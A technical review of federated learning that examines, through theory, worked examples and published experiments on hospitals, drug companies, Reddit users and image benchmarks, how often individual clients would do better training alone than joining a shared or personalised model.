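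Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, find the same pattern without assuming anything about how the clients' averages arise. They combine a client's estimate with any independent outside estimate. If e₀ is the expected squared error of the client's own estimate, and e₁ is the error of the outside one as a guess at the client's true average, the best share to borrow is

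e₀/(e₀ + e₁)

Borrowing this share reduces the client's error by the same fraction. Borrowing less still helps, as does borrowing up to twice as much, but beyond that the client does worse than it would alone. The best share is above zero whenever the local estimate has some variance.

The best share to borrow is never zero, but it can be tiny. In the earlier length-of-stay example, the two hospitals' averages are 10 days apart. If individual stays have a standard deviation of 20 days, the small hospital's 1,000 patients give an e₀ of 0.4, and e₁ is about 100. The small hospital should then give the large hospital's data a share of 0.4%, which would cut its error by 0.4%. Any share above 0.8% would leave it worse off than using its own data alone, and federated averaging would use 90%. If the small hospital had only five patients, it should borrow 44% and would cut its error by 44%. It cannot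 calculate either share exactly, because e₁ depends on the gap between the two true averages, and it is still trying to estimate its own. Grimberg and colleagues make the same point about their formula, and doubt whether any practical method can always attain the best share.

The benefit of using the shared model also shrinks as a client collects more of its own data, provided the data describes the right population. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (Jiang and Vidyashankar, 2026) shows this for a method that predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of records with similar inputs. Once the client has enough data to remove all chance error, mixing in the shared model can only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged.

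The exception is a client whose future patients differ from its past ones. Suppose a hospital estimates a value of 0 from its own records, its partner estimates 2, and the shared model predicts 1. An equal mix of the local and shared models then predicts 0.5. If the true value for the hospital's new patients is still 0, using the mix instead of the local model raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25. If the true value has moved to 1, the mix lowers the error from 1 to 0.25. A hospital whose patient population is changing may therefore have a lasting reason to join, even if it has plenty of records.

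### An unusual client can still lose

Donahue and Kleinberg calculate expected errors over the random draw of the clients' true averages, so their guarantee is ex ante in the sense used in the first section. As they point out, a client that happens to be unusual may do much worse.

Their formulas can be used to estimate how often a client loses by joining a federation that lowers expected error on average. Take three clients with 5 records each, where joining lowers the expected error from 2 to 1.33 on average. A client whose true average lies two standard deviations from the population mean has an expected error of 2.67 in the federation, so it would do better alone. The break-even point is about 1.6 standard deviations. If the true averages follow a normal distribution, roughly 11% of clients lie beyond that point and lose by joining.

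Mixing reduces this problem but does not remove it. If three clients with 30 records each all use a weight of 0.75, which is best on average, each still has about an 8% chance of being better off alone. A client could choose a better weight if it knew how unusual it was, but in this model it does not know.

Results also depend on which records each client happens to have. Jiang and Vidyashankar distinguish the average gain a training procedure would deliver if the clients could repeat it with fresh data from the gain between the two models actually trained. A hospital deciding which model to deploy should care about the gain between its two models, which it can estimate on records held back from training. A federation deciding whether to recommend the procedure to future members needs the average gain, and has to allow for the extra uncertainty in the training data. A positive test result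 for one pair of models is therefore weaker evidence about the procedure than about those models.

### From averages to trained models

Exact errors are available only for simple models, so for others researchers compare upper bounds on the error. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, derive such bounds for models with a smooth, strongly convex loss. Their bounds concern excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best possible model for the client. With high probability,

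- the local model's excess error is at most C/nₖ
- the shared model's excess error for client k is at most C/N + 2dₖ

Here nₖ is the client's number of records, N is the federation's total, dₖ is the distance between the client's data distribution and the federation's average distribution, and C depends on the loss and the number of parameters. A client with most of the records gains little from replacing nₖ with N, and if its data is also atypical, the distance term may outweigh that gain. Zhang, Wei and Berry conclude that atypical clients with large datasets have the most reason to opt out.

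Comparing two upper bounds does not show which error is larger, since either bound may be loose. Zhang, Wei and Berry acknowledge this, but argue that clients may have to decide using the bounds anyway, because they do not know their exact distributions. They also ran a small simulation in which a client with 50 records joined one with 400. The first client did best with nearly the standard weighting when the noise in its labels had almost the same centre as its partner's, and did best alone when the centres were far apart.

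Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, go further and ask how well any method could do. They first posted their main result in 2021 as a "theorem of the alternative", in which either federated averaging or purely local training is minimax optimal. A method's worst-case error is its largest error on any problem in a given class, and the method is minimax optimal if no other method has a lower worst-case error. Chen and colleagues use a looser version, rate optimality, which ignores constant factors, so a method whose worst-case error is always three times the minimum still qualifies.

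Their classes of problems differ in R², a limit on the average squared distance between the clients' best parameters and the centre of those parameters. If m clients hold N records in all, and constants are dropped, then for the error averaged over clients

- federated averaging has a worst-case error of 1/N + R²
- local training has a worst-case error of m/N
- no method can do better than 1/N plus the smaller of R² and m/N

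So federated averaging is optimal when R² is below m/N, and local training is optimal when R² is above it. Since m/N is one over the average number of records per client, this is essentially Donahue and Kleinberg's threshold, extended to a much wider range of models. The loss must still be smooth and strongly convex, which excludes neural networks, and the proof that local training is optimal requires clients to have roughly similar numbers of records.

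An individual client cannot tell from the theorem whether to join. For example, 100 clients might have 5 records each, with μ = 10 and a true average of 0 for 99 of them and 3 for the last. Local training gives each client an error of 2. Plain averaging lowers the mean error to 0.11 but raises the last client's error to 8.8.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for each client's own error, which requires every client's parameters to lie within a distance R of the centre. In this example, R would have to be large enough to include the outlying client, which would put the whole federation in the range where local training is optimal. The other 99 clients would still do far better with the shared model. The result concerns the worst case over a class of problems, so the method that is optimal by this standard may be a poor choice for a particular problem in that class.

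Ignoring constants also hides gains that matter to a client. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model with 10 records per client and a very large number of clients, plain averaging and local training both give an error of about 1, and the best mix of the two gives 0.5. Halving the error does not affect rate optimality. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two basic methods are enough in practice. They also prove that fine-tuning the shared model on local data is minimax optimal under some extra conditions, though real personalised algorithms can still leave clients worse off.

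The theorem supports a simple strategy of training both models, testing them on held-out records, and deploying the better one. This strategy is rate-optimal for prediction tasks and doesn't require knowing R in advance. However, as with any measured gain, the client sees the result only after taking on most of the burden of participating.

### Knowing which clients are similar

A single number such as R also does not show which clients resemble each other. Zhao, Wang and Lin (2023), in *The Aggregation–Heterogeneity Trade-off in Federated Learning*, consider two clusters of equal size, with identical clients within each cluster and large differences between the clusters. With 100 clients, 10 records each, μ = 10 and cluster averages 10 units apart, local training gives an error of 1, averaging over all clients gives about 25, and averaging within each cluster gives 0.02. This is consistent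 with the result of Chen and colleagues, because their worst case includes federations with the same overall spread but no clusters.

Zhao and colleagues propose that each client average only over its nearest neighbours, the clients whose true parameters are closest to its own. A larger neighbourhood lowers the variance but brings in clients that are less similar. The best size therefore grows with the number of clients in the federation and shrinks as each client's own dataset grows. They prove that, for a suitable class of problems, this method is rate-optimal, while plain averaging and local training are not.

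The method assumes clients know which other clients are their neighbours. Zhao and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no method can improve on the rate of local training in the worst case, even with an unlimited number of clients. To see why, imagine swapping two clients' true averages. No other client's data changes, so only these two clients' records can be used to work out which average belongs to which client. If the averages differ by about as much as the error in a local estimate, there are too few records to tell.

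Clusters as far apart as those in the example would be easy to detect from the local estimates, so grouping algorithms can work when clients differ sharply. Grouping is harder when clients differ by about as much as the uncertainty in their own estimates. Even then, when each client is estimating a single average, the proof only rules out a worst-case error below about 35% of the local one, so a method might still remove up to 65% of the error. Adding partners cannot reduce the error below that floor, so a client would have to collect more of its own records to do so.

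## How often does the shared model lose to local training in practice?

The theory gives thresholds at which a client should stay out, but they depend on quantities that nobody can calculate for a neural network. To find out how often clients do worse by joining, researchers have to train a local model for every client and compare it with the shared one. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) reports an early large-scale comparison of this kind.

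Yu and colleagues' main task was next-word prediction on November 2017 posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Each user was a client with 150 to 500 posts. The earliest 90% of each user's posts were used for training and the rest for testing. The shared model had about 10 million parameters and was trained for 5,000 rounds, with 100 users in each round. Each user also had a local model trained from scratch on only that user's posts. For a second task, Yu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 simulated clients so that each had a different mix of classes.

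With plain federated averaging, the shared model was less accurate than the local one for 7,377 Reddit users (9.22%) and for one of the 100 image clients.

In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, the clients with the most data are the first to refuse to join the shared model. The Reddit users who did worse with the shared model tended instead to have few words, a small vocabulary and sentences unlike anyone else's, such as "gucci gang gucci gang gucci gang". A local model can learn such repetitive text from a handful of posts. In the theory, these users' records vary very little (μ is small), so local training can be the better choice even with a small dataset.

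The shared model's mean accuracy in predicting words was 20.3% for these users and 20.0% overall. Screening for clients with low accuracy would have missed them, because the shared model did poorly for them only in comparison with their own local models. The server's operator also had little reason to look for them. When Yu and colleagues retrained the shared model without these users, its mean accuracy changed by about a hundredth of a percentage point. In a federation of ten hospitals, losing one member would probably affect the shared model more.

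### Why privacy noise and robust averaging hurt unusual clients

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two common protections. With differential privacy, the server shrinks any client's update that exceeds a set size and adds random noise to the average. With robust aggregation, which guards against clients that send corrupted updates, the server uses each parameter's median instead of its average. The table shows how many clients did worse than with local training, before and after adapting the shared model to their own data.

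| How the server combines updates | Reddit users worse off | After adaptation | Image clients worse off (of 100) | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.22% | 0.04% | 1 | 0 |
| Differential privacy | 21.16% | 1.85% | 11 | 0 |
| Median | 52.15% | 18.72% | 34 | 0 |

Suppose five clients send updates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 3 for one parameter. The average is 0.72 and the median is 0.2. The median would still be 0.2 if the fifth update were 0.3 or 300, which helps if that client is an attacker. But if it is an honest client with unusual data, the shared model learns almost nothing from it. Shrinking large updates has a similar but milder effect. Adding noise affects every client, but it probably does the most damage to patterns found in only a few clients' data, since those are the weakest in the average.

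On word prediction, median aggregation lowered mean accuracy by 2.81 percentage points but raised the share of users for whom the shared model was less accurate than local training from 9% to 52%. Many users must therefore have been gaining very little from the shared model before the change. Differential privacy lowered mean accuracy by 1.42 points with fairly light noise; the model failed to train when Yu and colleagues added more. On the images, mean accuracy fell by 7.83 points with differential privacy and 11.89 with median aggregation.

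### What local adaptation recovered

A client can adapt the shared model on its own. Yu and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning only the top layer, and two methods that also penalise the model for drifting too far from what it learned from other clients. They tested these on 79,097 of the Reddit users, leaving out those with too little usable text.

After the plain average was adapted, only 28 users still did worse than with local training. Users with poor local models improved the most, and most of them had already gained from joining. Users with good local models improved less, but nearly all of them improved enough to do better than with local training.

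With the median, 14,809 users still did better alone. Yu and colleagues suspect that these users had so little influence on the median that the shared model was a bad starting point for their data. The recovery may also be somewhat overstated, because the results appear to use whichever of the four methods worked best for each user. If Yu and colleagues chose that method using the test posts, some users came out ahead by chance.

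### Skewed classes

CIFAR-10 gave a very different answer in *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (2026). One of its baselines combines all the clients' separately trained models into a single ensemble that serves everyone. This ensemble was less accurate than the local model for 87% of clients when the classes were least unevenly spread, and for 95% and 98% as the skew increased. (The paper's own personalised method left at most 3.3% worse off.)

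Skew makes the local task easier, as in the extreme case of a client whose records all have the same label. The methods also differed, since Yu and colleagues trained one model jointly for 1,000 rounds, whereas the ensemble combined models trained separately. The gap between 1% and 98% therefore reflects both how the data were divided and how the models were combined, so neither figure can be generalized to CIFAR-10 as a whole.

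The shared model can also beat local training for every client. In one chemistry experiment in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes* (2025), clients held different amounts of data about different families of molecules and shared part of a model. The shared model's squared error was 0.082, while the models that clients trained alone averaged 0.156. The client with the most data had an error of 0.095 when it trained alone, so it also gained from sharing, but far less than the average client.

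### Negative transfer in graph networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Kabgere and Shylaja (2026), in *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, built a federation of six clients. Three held real citation networks, and three held synthetic imitations of co-purchase and co-authorship networks. Because the clients' data had different features and classes, each client kept its own input and output layers and shared only the middle layers. For comparison, each client trained the entire model alone with the same amount of computing.

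One synthetic client reached 50% accuracy alone but only 22% to 30% in the federation, depending on the training method. Its items had about 17 links each, compared with 3 to 5 in the citation networks. Mean accuracy across the six clients was 74.5% with federated averaging and a standard type of graph network, so the mean alone doesn't show how badly this client did.

Kabgere and Shylaja looked for warning signs that a client could check before training. One candidate was degree divergence, which measures how much the number of links per item differs between a client and the rest. Another was spectral divergence, which compares the networks' overall structure using the eigenvalues of their link matrices. The table gives each measure's correlation with the harm to clients under FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model.

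| Measure | Six clients | Twenty clients |
|---|---|---|
| Degree divergence | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Spectral divergence | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The fourteen added clients were all synthetic. Kabgere and Shylaja concluded that spectral divergence had mostly separated real networks from synthetic ones, a split that happened to match which clients were harmed in the small federation. Degree divergence held up better, even among the synthetic clients alone, but its rank correlation with harm was not statistically significant, so a few extreme clients may account for much of the result.

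They then tested whether the links cause the harm by changing a client's links while keeping its items, features and classes fixed. Harm was not significantly related to degree divergence. The unusual client's updates were smaller than the others' in all 24 runs and so had less influence, which could explain the harm. Scaling them up raised its accuracy by 8 points on average, but the results varied too much to rule out chance. A client with an unusual network has some reason to be cautious, but it would still have to train both a local and a shared model to find out whether joining leaves it worse off.

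### Drug companies

Real federations rarely publish results for each member. The best-documented exception is MELLODDY, in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models together between 2019 and 2022. They wanted to predict a molecule's behaviour in laboratory tests from its chemical structure, without revealing their compounds to competitors. The companies jointly trained the lower layers of a neural network, but each kept private output layers for its own tests, so the result was partly personalised (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*).

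All ten companies did better with the shared model than with the models they had trained alone. The shared model typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% at estimating how active they were. According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own classification models already scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a score of 0.7 to 0.712. The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports markedly larger gains on tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and clears a drug.

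Each company's result is an aggregate over many tests, and the shared model may well have done worse on some of them. The platform let a company choose the better model for each test, using one set of data to choose and another to score the choice. Gains also varied between companies. Slides from MELLODDY on the second of the three yearly training runs give a mean improvement of 1.63% on one group of tests, with a standard deviation of 0.013. If that is the spread of the improvement across the ten companies, written as a fraction, it equals 1.3 percentage points, and the company with the worst result probably gained almost nothing in that run or even lost slightly.

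Computing for the third year cost $1.19 million, or about $119,000 per company if they had split it equally. Staff time, legal work and security audits were extra. Joining was probably still cheap for a drug company if the predictions prevent even a few failed experiments, but the accuracy figures alone cannot show that it was individually rational.

The companies also needed privacy protection, because tests had shown that someone who saw a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in its data. Oldenhof and colleagues rejected differential privacy because it reduced the model's accuracy too much. Instead, they used secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that only their sum can be read. This hides each company's contribution without limiting how much an unusual client can influence the model.

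Less detail is available about a newer federation. Five companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, fine-tuned OpenFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them, on more than 20,000 private structures. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* states that the shared model outperformed every model fine-tuned on one company's data. Apheris, which supplies the software, gives no separate figures for each company. The 1,056 test structures came from all five companies, so a company's own model could have scored worse on this test and still been better for its own drug targets. Three of the five have joined a follow-up project on how tightly molecules bind to proteins, which is perhaps the best sign that members found the federation worthwhile.

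*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot in which five companies are still testing whether federated learning helps with biologic drugs such as antibodies. Laboratories use different methods for these drugs, which makes it harder for a model to work across organisations.

### Hospitals

*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) covered federations of 3 to 50 clinics and tested each clinic's models on the 20% of its records held out from training. The shared model generally ranked patients by risk better than the local models did, but the benefit was "not uniform" across clinics.

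*Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) compares a shared model with local ones on five cardiovascular datasets. It reports that the shared model was "competitive with or exceeding" the local model for four of the five clients. At the largest client, Framingham, the two models scored within 0.5% of each other. A client in that position gains nothing to offset the burdens of taking part and should probably train alone, so counting it as a success overstates the case for joining.

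Comparisons with pooled data are even less useful to a hospital deciding whether to join. *Federated learning in medicine*, a 2020 study of ten institutions, found that federated models reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on everyone's pooled records. Keeping the records apart therefore lost little accuracy, but the comparison does not show whether an institution with plenty of good data would have done better alone.

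### Giving local training a fair test

The local model should be the best one the client could realistically build. Researchers often give it the same design and settings as the shared model, as in the cardiovascular comparison. Settings chosen for a large federation may work poorly for one hospital, and a network with 10 million parameters is probably too large for a few hundred Reddit posts. Better local models might have raised the 9.22% that Yu and colleagues found.

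In a comparison by Kabgere and Shylaja, one federated method's whole gain over another came from a badly tuned baseline. Their version of FedProx, which adjusted its penalty to each client's network, reached 76.2% accuracy, while the ordinary version reached 71.8%, a statistically significant difference. But its average penalty was 0.68, compared with 0.02 in the ordinary version. When they gave every client the same penalty of 0.68, accuracy was 76.9%.

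The local models had the same computing budget as the federated ones. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of collaboration, but it doesn't quite match what a client could do if it didn't join. A hospital that stays out can keep training until its model stops improving, or spend the money it has saved on labelling more scans.

The test data should represent the cases on which the client will use the model. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) defines the gain from federation as the local model's expected loss minus the federated model's, both measured on the client's own target distribution. Suppose ten equal clients each have a local model that is 90% accurate on their own data and 50% accurate on everyone else's, while the shared model is 80% accurate everywhere. On pooled test data, the local models average 54%, so the shared model appears 26 percentage points better, but every client would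 lose 10 points on its own data by switching to it.

*FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of physical activity recognition, shows how much the choice of test data can affect results. Its personalised models scored between 55% and 70% on pooled test data but over 80% on each client's own data. The paper concludes that clients benefit from the federation, but its comparison, as printed, does not establish a gain over local training because it sets the personalised models' scores on clients' own data against the local models' scores on pooled data.

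Averages can hide clients that do worse with the shared model, even when the test data is right. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning language models on financial and medical questions, reports local training only as a mean over five clients, so readers can't tell whether any of them did better alone. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) instead counts the clients whose accuracy falls below a chosen level. This finds clients with poor models, but it would have missed the Reddit users who did worse with the shared model despite above-average accuracy. More usefully, *FedeKD* (2026) calculates each client's change in accuracy relative to local training, then reports the average, the worst case and the 10th percentile.

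Measuring results for individual clients requires much larger test sets than measuring averages across clients. If two models give different predictions in 20% of cases, a client needs roughly 2,000 test records to distinguish a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy from chance. With 50 records, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 6 points.

Small test sets also distort the count of clients that do worse with the shared model. Suppose all 100 clients in a federation truly gain 3 points from it, and each measures its gain on 50 records. About 32 of them would appear to lose. Yu and colleagues may have miscounted some Reddit users for this reason, since the test set for a less active user, a tenth of that user's posts, might contain only a hundred or so words. Their image counts are less prone to this error because they measured accuracy for each class on the full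 CIFAR-10 test set and weighted the results by each client's mix of classes. That method works when clients differ only in how common each class is, so hospitals whose scanners or patients also differ would need enough test records of their own.

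## Why do some personalised methods still leave clients worse off?

A personalised model only has to suit one client, so it should rarely do worse than local training. In Yu and colleagues' Reddit experiment, only 28 of 79,097 users would have done better training alone once they had adapted a plainly averaged model to their own posts. Other personalised methods do much worse. In *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, Brianna Mueller and Nick Street tested one that gave 71% of the institutions in a brain-scan federation a less accurate model than they could have trained alone.

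### How a client gets its own model

Ditto, one of the best-known methods, pulls each client's model towards a shared one. The federation trains the shared parameters w in the usual way, and client k chooses its own parameters v to minimise

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖²

where Fₖ is the average loss on the client's own records and ‖v − w‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. Setting λ to 0 gives local training, and a very large λ gives the shared model. In the earlier length-of-stay example, the small hospital's patients stay 20 days on average and the shared model predicts 11. Ditto would predict 17 days for this hospital with λ = 1 and 12.5 with λ = 10. Both beat 11, but a hospital with 1,000 patients would do better still with its own figure of 20. A related method, pFedMe, uses the same penalty but trains the shared model to be a good centre for the personal ones, choosing the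 w that makes the clients' penalised losses lowest in total.

Mixing methods average a local and a shared model, or minimise a weighted sum of the client's own loss and the whole federation's. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) derives an upper bound on the error of the weighted sum. The best weight on the federation's loss, judged by this bound, is zero if

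Φ > √(d/m)

where Φ measures how far the client's data distribution is from the federation's, d is the complexity of the model and m is the number of records per client. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, a client should train alone if its Φ is above 0.1. Donahue and Kleinberg's exact calculation is more favourable, since ideal weights harm nobody in expectation, but a client still has to find those weights.

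In IFCA, a clustering method, the server keeps several models, and each client helps train the one with the lowest loss on that client's data.

A fourth family builds a separate average for each client. FedAMP gives more weight to clients whose parameters are close to the client's own. FedFomo, which Zhang, Sapra and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization*, tests other clients' models directly. The client downloads several of them and gives model n the weight

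wₙ = [L(θ) − L(θₙ)] / ‖θₙ − θ‖

where L is the loss on records the client has held back for validation, θ is its own model from the previous round and θₙ is the model under test. It sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest to sum to one. Suppose the client's model has a loss of 0.8. A model with a loss of 0.5 at a distance of 3 scores 0.1, a model with a loss of 0.7 at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.2, and the client ignores a model with a loss of 0.9. Its new model is then one third the first and two thirds the second. If nothing improves on its previous model, the client keeps that.

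FedFomo's rule doesn't guarantee that clients avoid ending up worse off, because its weights are a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as changing in a straight line between one model and another. This can be wrong, since averaging two good neural networks can produce a poor one, as McMahan and colleagues found with digit recognition.

### Ditto, FedAMP and clustering against local training

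In *SP-CACW*, Kiselman and Levy (2026) compared several of these methods by their accuracy for one chosen client. In the CIFAR-100 tests, 20 clients formed four groups with no image classes in common. In the Shakespeare tests, models predicted the next character in the text of a play. In the rotated-digit tests, each of 89 clients had images turned four degrees further than the previous client's. In the relabelled-digit tests, seven clients formed three groups that used different labels for the same digits. The table gives the chosen client's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

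| Task | Own data only | Ditto | FedAMP | Clustering | SP-CACW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, low noise | 27.4 | 20.9 | 35.9 | 25.0 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100, high noise | 37.0 | 23.7 | 42.9 | 28.8 | 52.2 |
| Shakespeare, 15 clients | 47.2 | 51.3 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Shakespeare, 30 clients | 43.7 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 48.7 | 51.6 |
| Rotated digits | 85.2 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 89.4 |
| Relabelled digits | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 94.9 |

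Ditto and clustering each did worse than local training on four of the six tasks, and FedAMP did worse on three, though some of the differences are within the noise. The rotated digits have no natural groups, so clustering has to draw arbitrary boundaries. Ditto fell 13 points short of local training on the noisier CIFAR-100 task, probably because λ was far too large for this client, since a small enough λ makes Ditto almost identical to local training.

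### Mueller and Street's eight comparisons

Mueller and Street counted how many clients lost, which averages cannot show. For client i they define the gain from collaboration as

Δᵢ = Acc(gᵢ) − Acc(fᵢ)

where gᵢ is the personalised predictor, fᵢ is a model the client trained independently, and Acc is expected accuracy on the client's own data distribution. Client-level negative transfer means that Δᵢ is below zero. In the experiments they counted a client as worse off only if it lost more than 0.5 points, to allow for noise.

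The experiments used eight data settings. Three divide CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with different degrees of class skew, and a fourth divides DomainNet, a set of images in six visual styles, among 12 clients. The other four use brain scans from 8 institutions, intensive-care records from 50 hospitals, pancreas cells from 4 studies and simulated transactions from 5 banks. The last three are scored on a measure better suited to rare outcomes than plain accuracy.

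All the methods they tested let clients use different model designs, which rules out Ditto, pFedMe, FedAMP and FedFomo. The five existing methods were:

- FedGH, in which clients share the final layer of the network.
- FML, in which each client's private model and a shared model learn to imitate each other's predictions.
- FedTGP, in which clients share a typical internal representation of each class.
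- pFedMoE, which mixes the features from a local and a shared network separately for each input.
- dFLMoE, in which clients exchange their final layers and weight them separately for each input.

The table shows the percentage of clients that each method left worse off, averaged over three runs. FedDES is Mueller and Street's own method.

| Setting | FedGH | FML | FedTGP | pFedMoE | dFLMoE | FedDES |
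|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest skew | 38 | 15 | 17 | 50 | 23 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, medium skew | 38 | 8 | 13 | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, mildest skew | 60 | 12 | 23 | 55 | 42 | 0 |
| DomainNet | 72 | 19 | 22 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| Brain scans | 21 | 21 | 54 | 71 | 38 | 8 |
| Intensive care | 51 | 32 | 67 | 47 | 45 | 15 |
| Pancreas cells | 17 | 17 | 17 | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Bank fraud | 47 | 60 | 80 | 47 | 60 | 13 |

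FedGH and FedTGP each left a majority of clients worse off in three settings, and pFedMoE did so in five. Even when a method improved the average, many clients could still do worse. On the intensive-care records, FML raised the average score from 66.2 to 68.1 but left about a third of the hospitals worse off.

Some of these rates are probably due largely to chance. An intensive-care hospital with 300 stays and a death rate of 20% would have only nine deaths in its test set, so one changed prediction could move its score by more than five points. A method with no effect would then appear to harm almost half the hospitals, which is about the rate for pFedMoE and dFLMoE. The two-thirds rate for FedTGP is more convincing because its average score also fell by 5.2 points. The rate for pFedMoE on the brain scans is also more convincing, because its average score there fell by 3.9 points.

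### Predictions that collaboration fixes and spoils

To find out where the losses come from, Mueller and Street compared individual predictions. Collaboration fixes a prediction if the independent model was wrong and the personalised one is right, and spoils it in the opposite case. A client's gain is the percentage fixed minus the percentage spoiled. The figures for DomainNet are:

| Method | Fixed (%) | Spoiled (%) | Gain (points) |
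|---|---|---|---|
| FedGH | 10.5 | 12.2 | −1.6 |
| FML | 12.6 | 8.6 | +4.0 |
| FedTGP | 11.4 | 10.2 | +1.2 |
| pFedMoE | 10.7 | 11.4 | −0.7 |
| dFLMoE | 9.9 | 9.7 | +0.2 |
| FedDES | 17.6 | 6.4 | +11.1 |

The accuracy of dFLMoE barely changed, but almost a fifth of the predictions switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A hospital whose average accuracy is unchanged might still object if the new errors are in the dangerous cases.

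Some predictions are spoiled because the "local" part of a personalised model is often not the model the client would have trained alone. pFedMoE can rely entirely on its local network for a given input, so in principle it could leave good local predictions unchanged. But it trains the local and shared networks together and fits the final layer to a mixture of the two, so turning off the shared network doesn't recover the independent model. Among the five existing methods, pFedMoE spoiled the most predictions in four of the five settings where Mueller and Street made this comparison.

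Another cause is that most methods merge the clients' knowledge before any client receives it. Suppose hospital A has useful data on a rare condition and hospital B records the same condition in a misleading way. A third hospital that receives only their average cannot use A's contribution without B's, however well it balances local and shared knowledge. Keeping part of the network private does not solve this. In the study by Kabgere and Shylaja, the graph-network client that lost more than half its achievable accuracy by joining kept its own input and output layers throughout and shared only the layers in between.

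Mueller and Street estimated the loss from merging by counting the cases that both the local and the personalised model got wrong but some other client's independent model got right. For FedGH, FML and FedTGP, such cases were 1.6 to 3.8 times as common as spoiled predictions. The count overstates what a client could gain, because with twelve models and ten classes, one model will often be right by luck.

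Choosing individual sources only helps if the receiving client can use what those sources learned. In dFLMoE, clients can weight each other's final layers, but these layers have to work on features that the receiving client's own network extracts. If that network never learned to distinguish two classes, another client's final layer can do little to separate them.

### Routing each input to chosen experts

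FedDES avoids both problems by never merging the models. It works as follows.

1. Each client trains a model alone, with any design it likes, and sends the finished model once to every other client. All clients then hold the same pool of "experts".
2. The client runs every expert on its own training records and notes which ones are right.
3. For a new input, it finds the training records on which the experts' outputs were most similar to their outputs now. It uses the nearest 7, 15 or 25 records, depending on the dataset.
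4. A graph neural network, which the client has trained for the purpose, scores each expert by its prediction on the new input and its performance on those similar records.
5. The client turns the scores into weights, many of which can be exactly zero, and takes the weighted average of the experts' predicted probabilities.

Testing a client's own expert on records it was trained on would overestimate its accuracy. For step 2, the client therefore predicts each record using versions of the expert trained without that record. These extra versions account for about three quarters of the method's computing.

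With FedDES, a hospital can rely on its own model for its usual patients and on another hospital's model for groups it rarely treats. On CIFAR-10 with the strongest skew, FedDES used about 8 of the 20 experts for a typical image and gave the client's own expert 27% of the weight. With the mildest skew, it used 17 experts.

Mueller and Street also tried a simpler version in which each client weights the models the same way for every input. This left 5%, 3% and 0% of clients worse off in the three CIFAR-10 settings, almost the same as the full method. However, it raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.6 points, compared with 2.2 to 5.7 for the full method. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from keeping the independent models intact and letting each client weight them. Choosing experts input by input mainly makes the gains larger.

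### Judging who is relevant

Selective methods depend on a client's judgement of its partners. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) defines a client's best result as the best it could achieve by training with any subset of the other clients. The paper calls a group a coalition if every member can reach its own best result without outsiders. In its example, the client with the most data gains nothing from the others and trains alone. *Find Your Friends* (2022) also allows a client to decline all partners. But a client with 19 potential partners has more than 500,000 subsets to choose from, so it must use a shortcut.

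Similarity is the usual shortcut, and it can mislead. Kiselman and Levy point out that a partner with slightly different data and little noise may be more useful than a near-identical partner with a lot of noise. In their method, SP-CACW, the client sends its current model to all its partners in each round. Each partner returns a gradient, which is the direction in which its data would change the model. In a simplified version of the problem, the best weight on partner i is

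αᵢ = max(0, τ − C₁bᵢ²) / (2C₂σᵢ²)

where bᵢ is the partner's bias (the average difference between its gradient and the client's), σᵢ² is the variance of its noise, C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the training steps, and τ makes the weights sum to one.

Suppose C₁ = 1.2, C₂ = 0.1 and the client's own noise variance is 1. One partner has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.25, a second has no bias but a variance of 4, and a third has a squared bias of 0.5. The client should put 28% of the weight on its own gradient, 65% on the first partner's, 7% on the second's and none on the third's, whatever the third partner's variance.

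SP-CACW beat local training on all six tasks in the table above. But it has to estimate the biases during training, and the main proof assumes that they stay constant. Even then, the proof shows only that the method's error bound is within about four times that of the best fixed weights, which does not rule out the method doing worse than local training.

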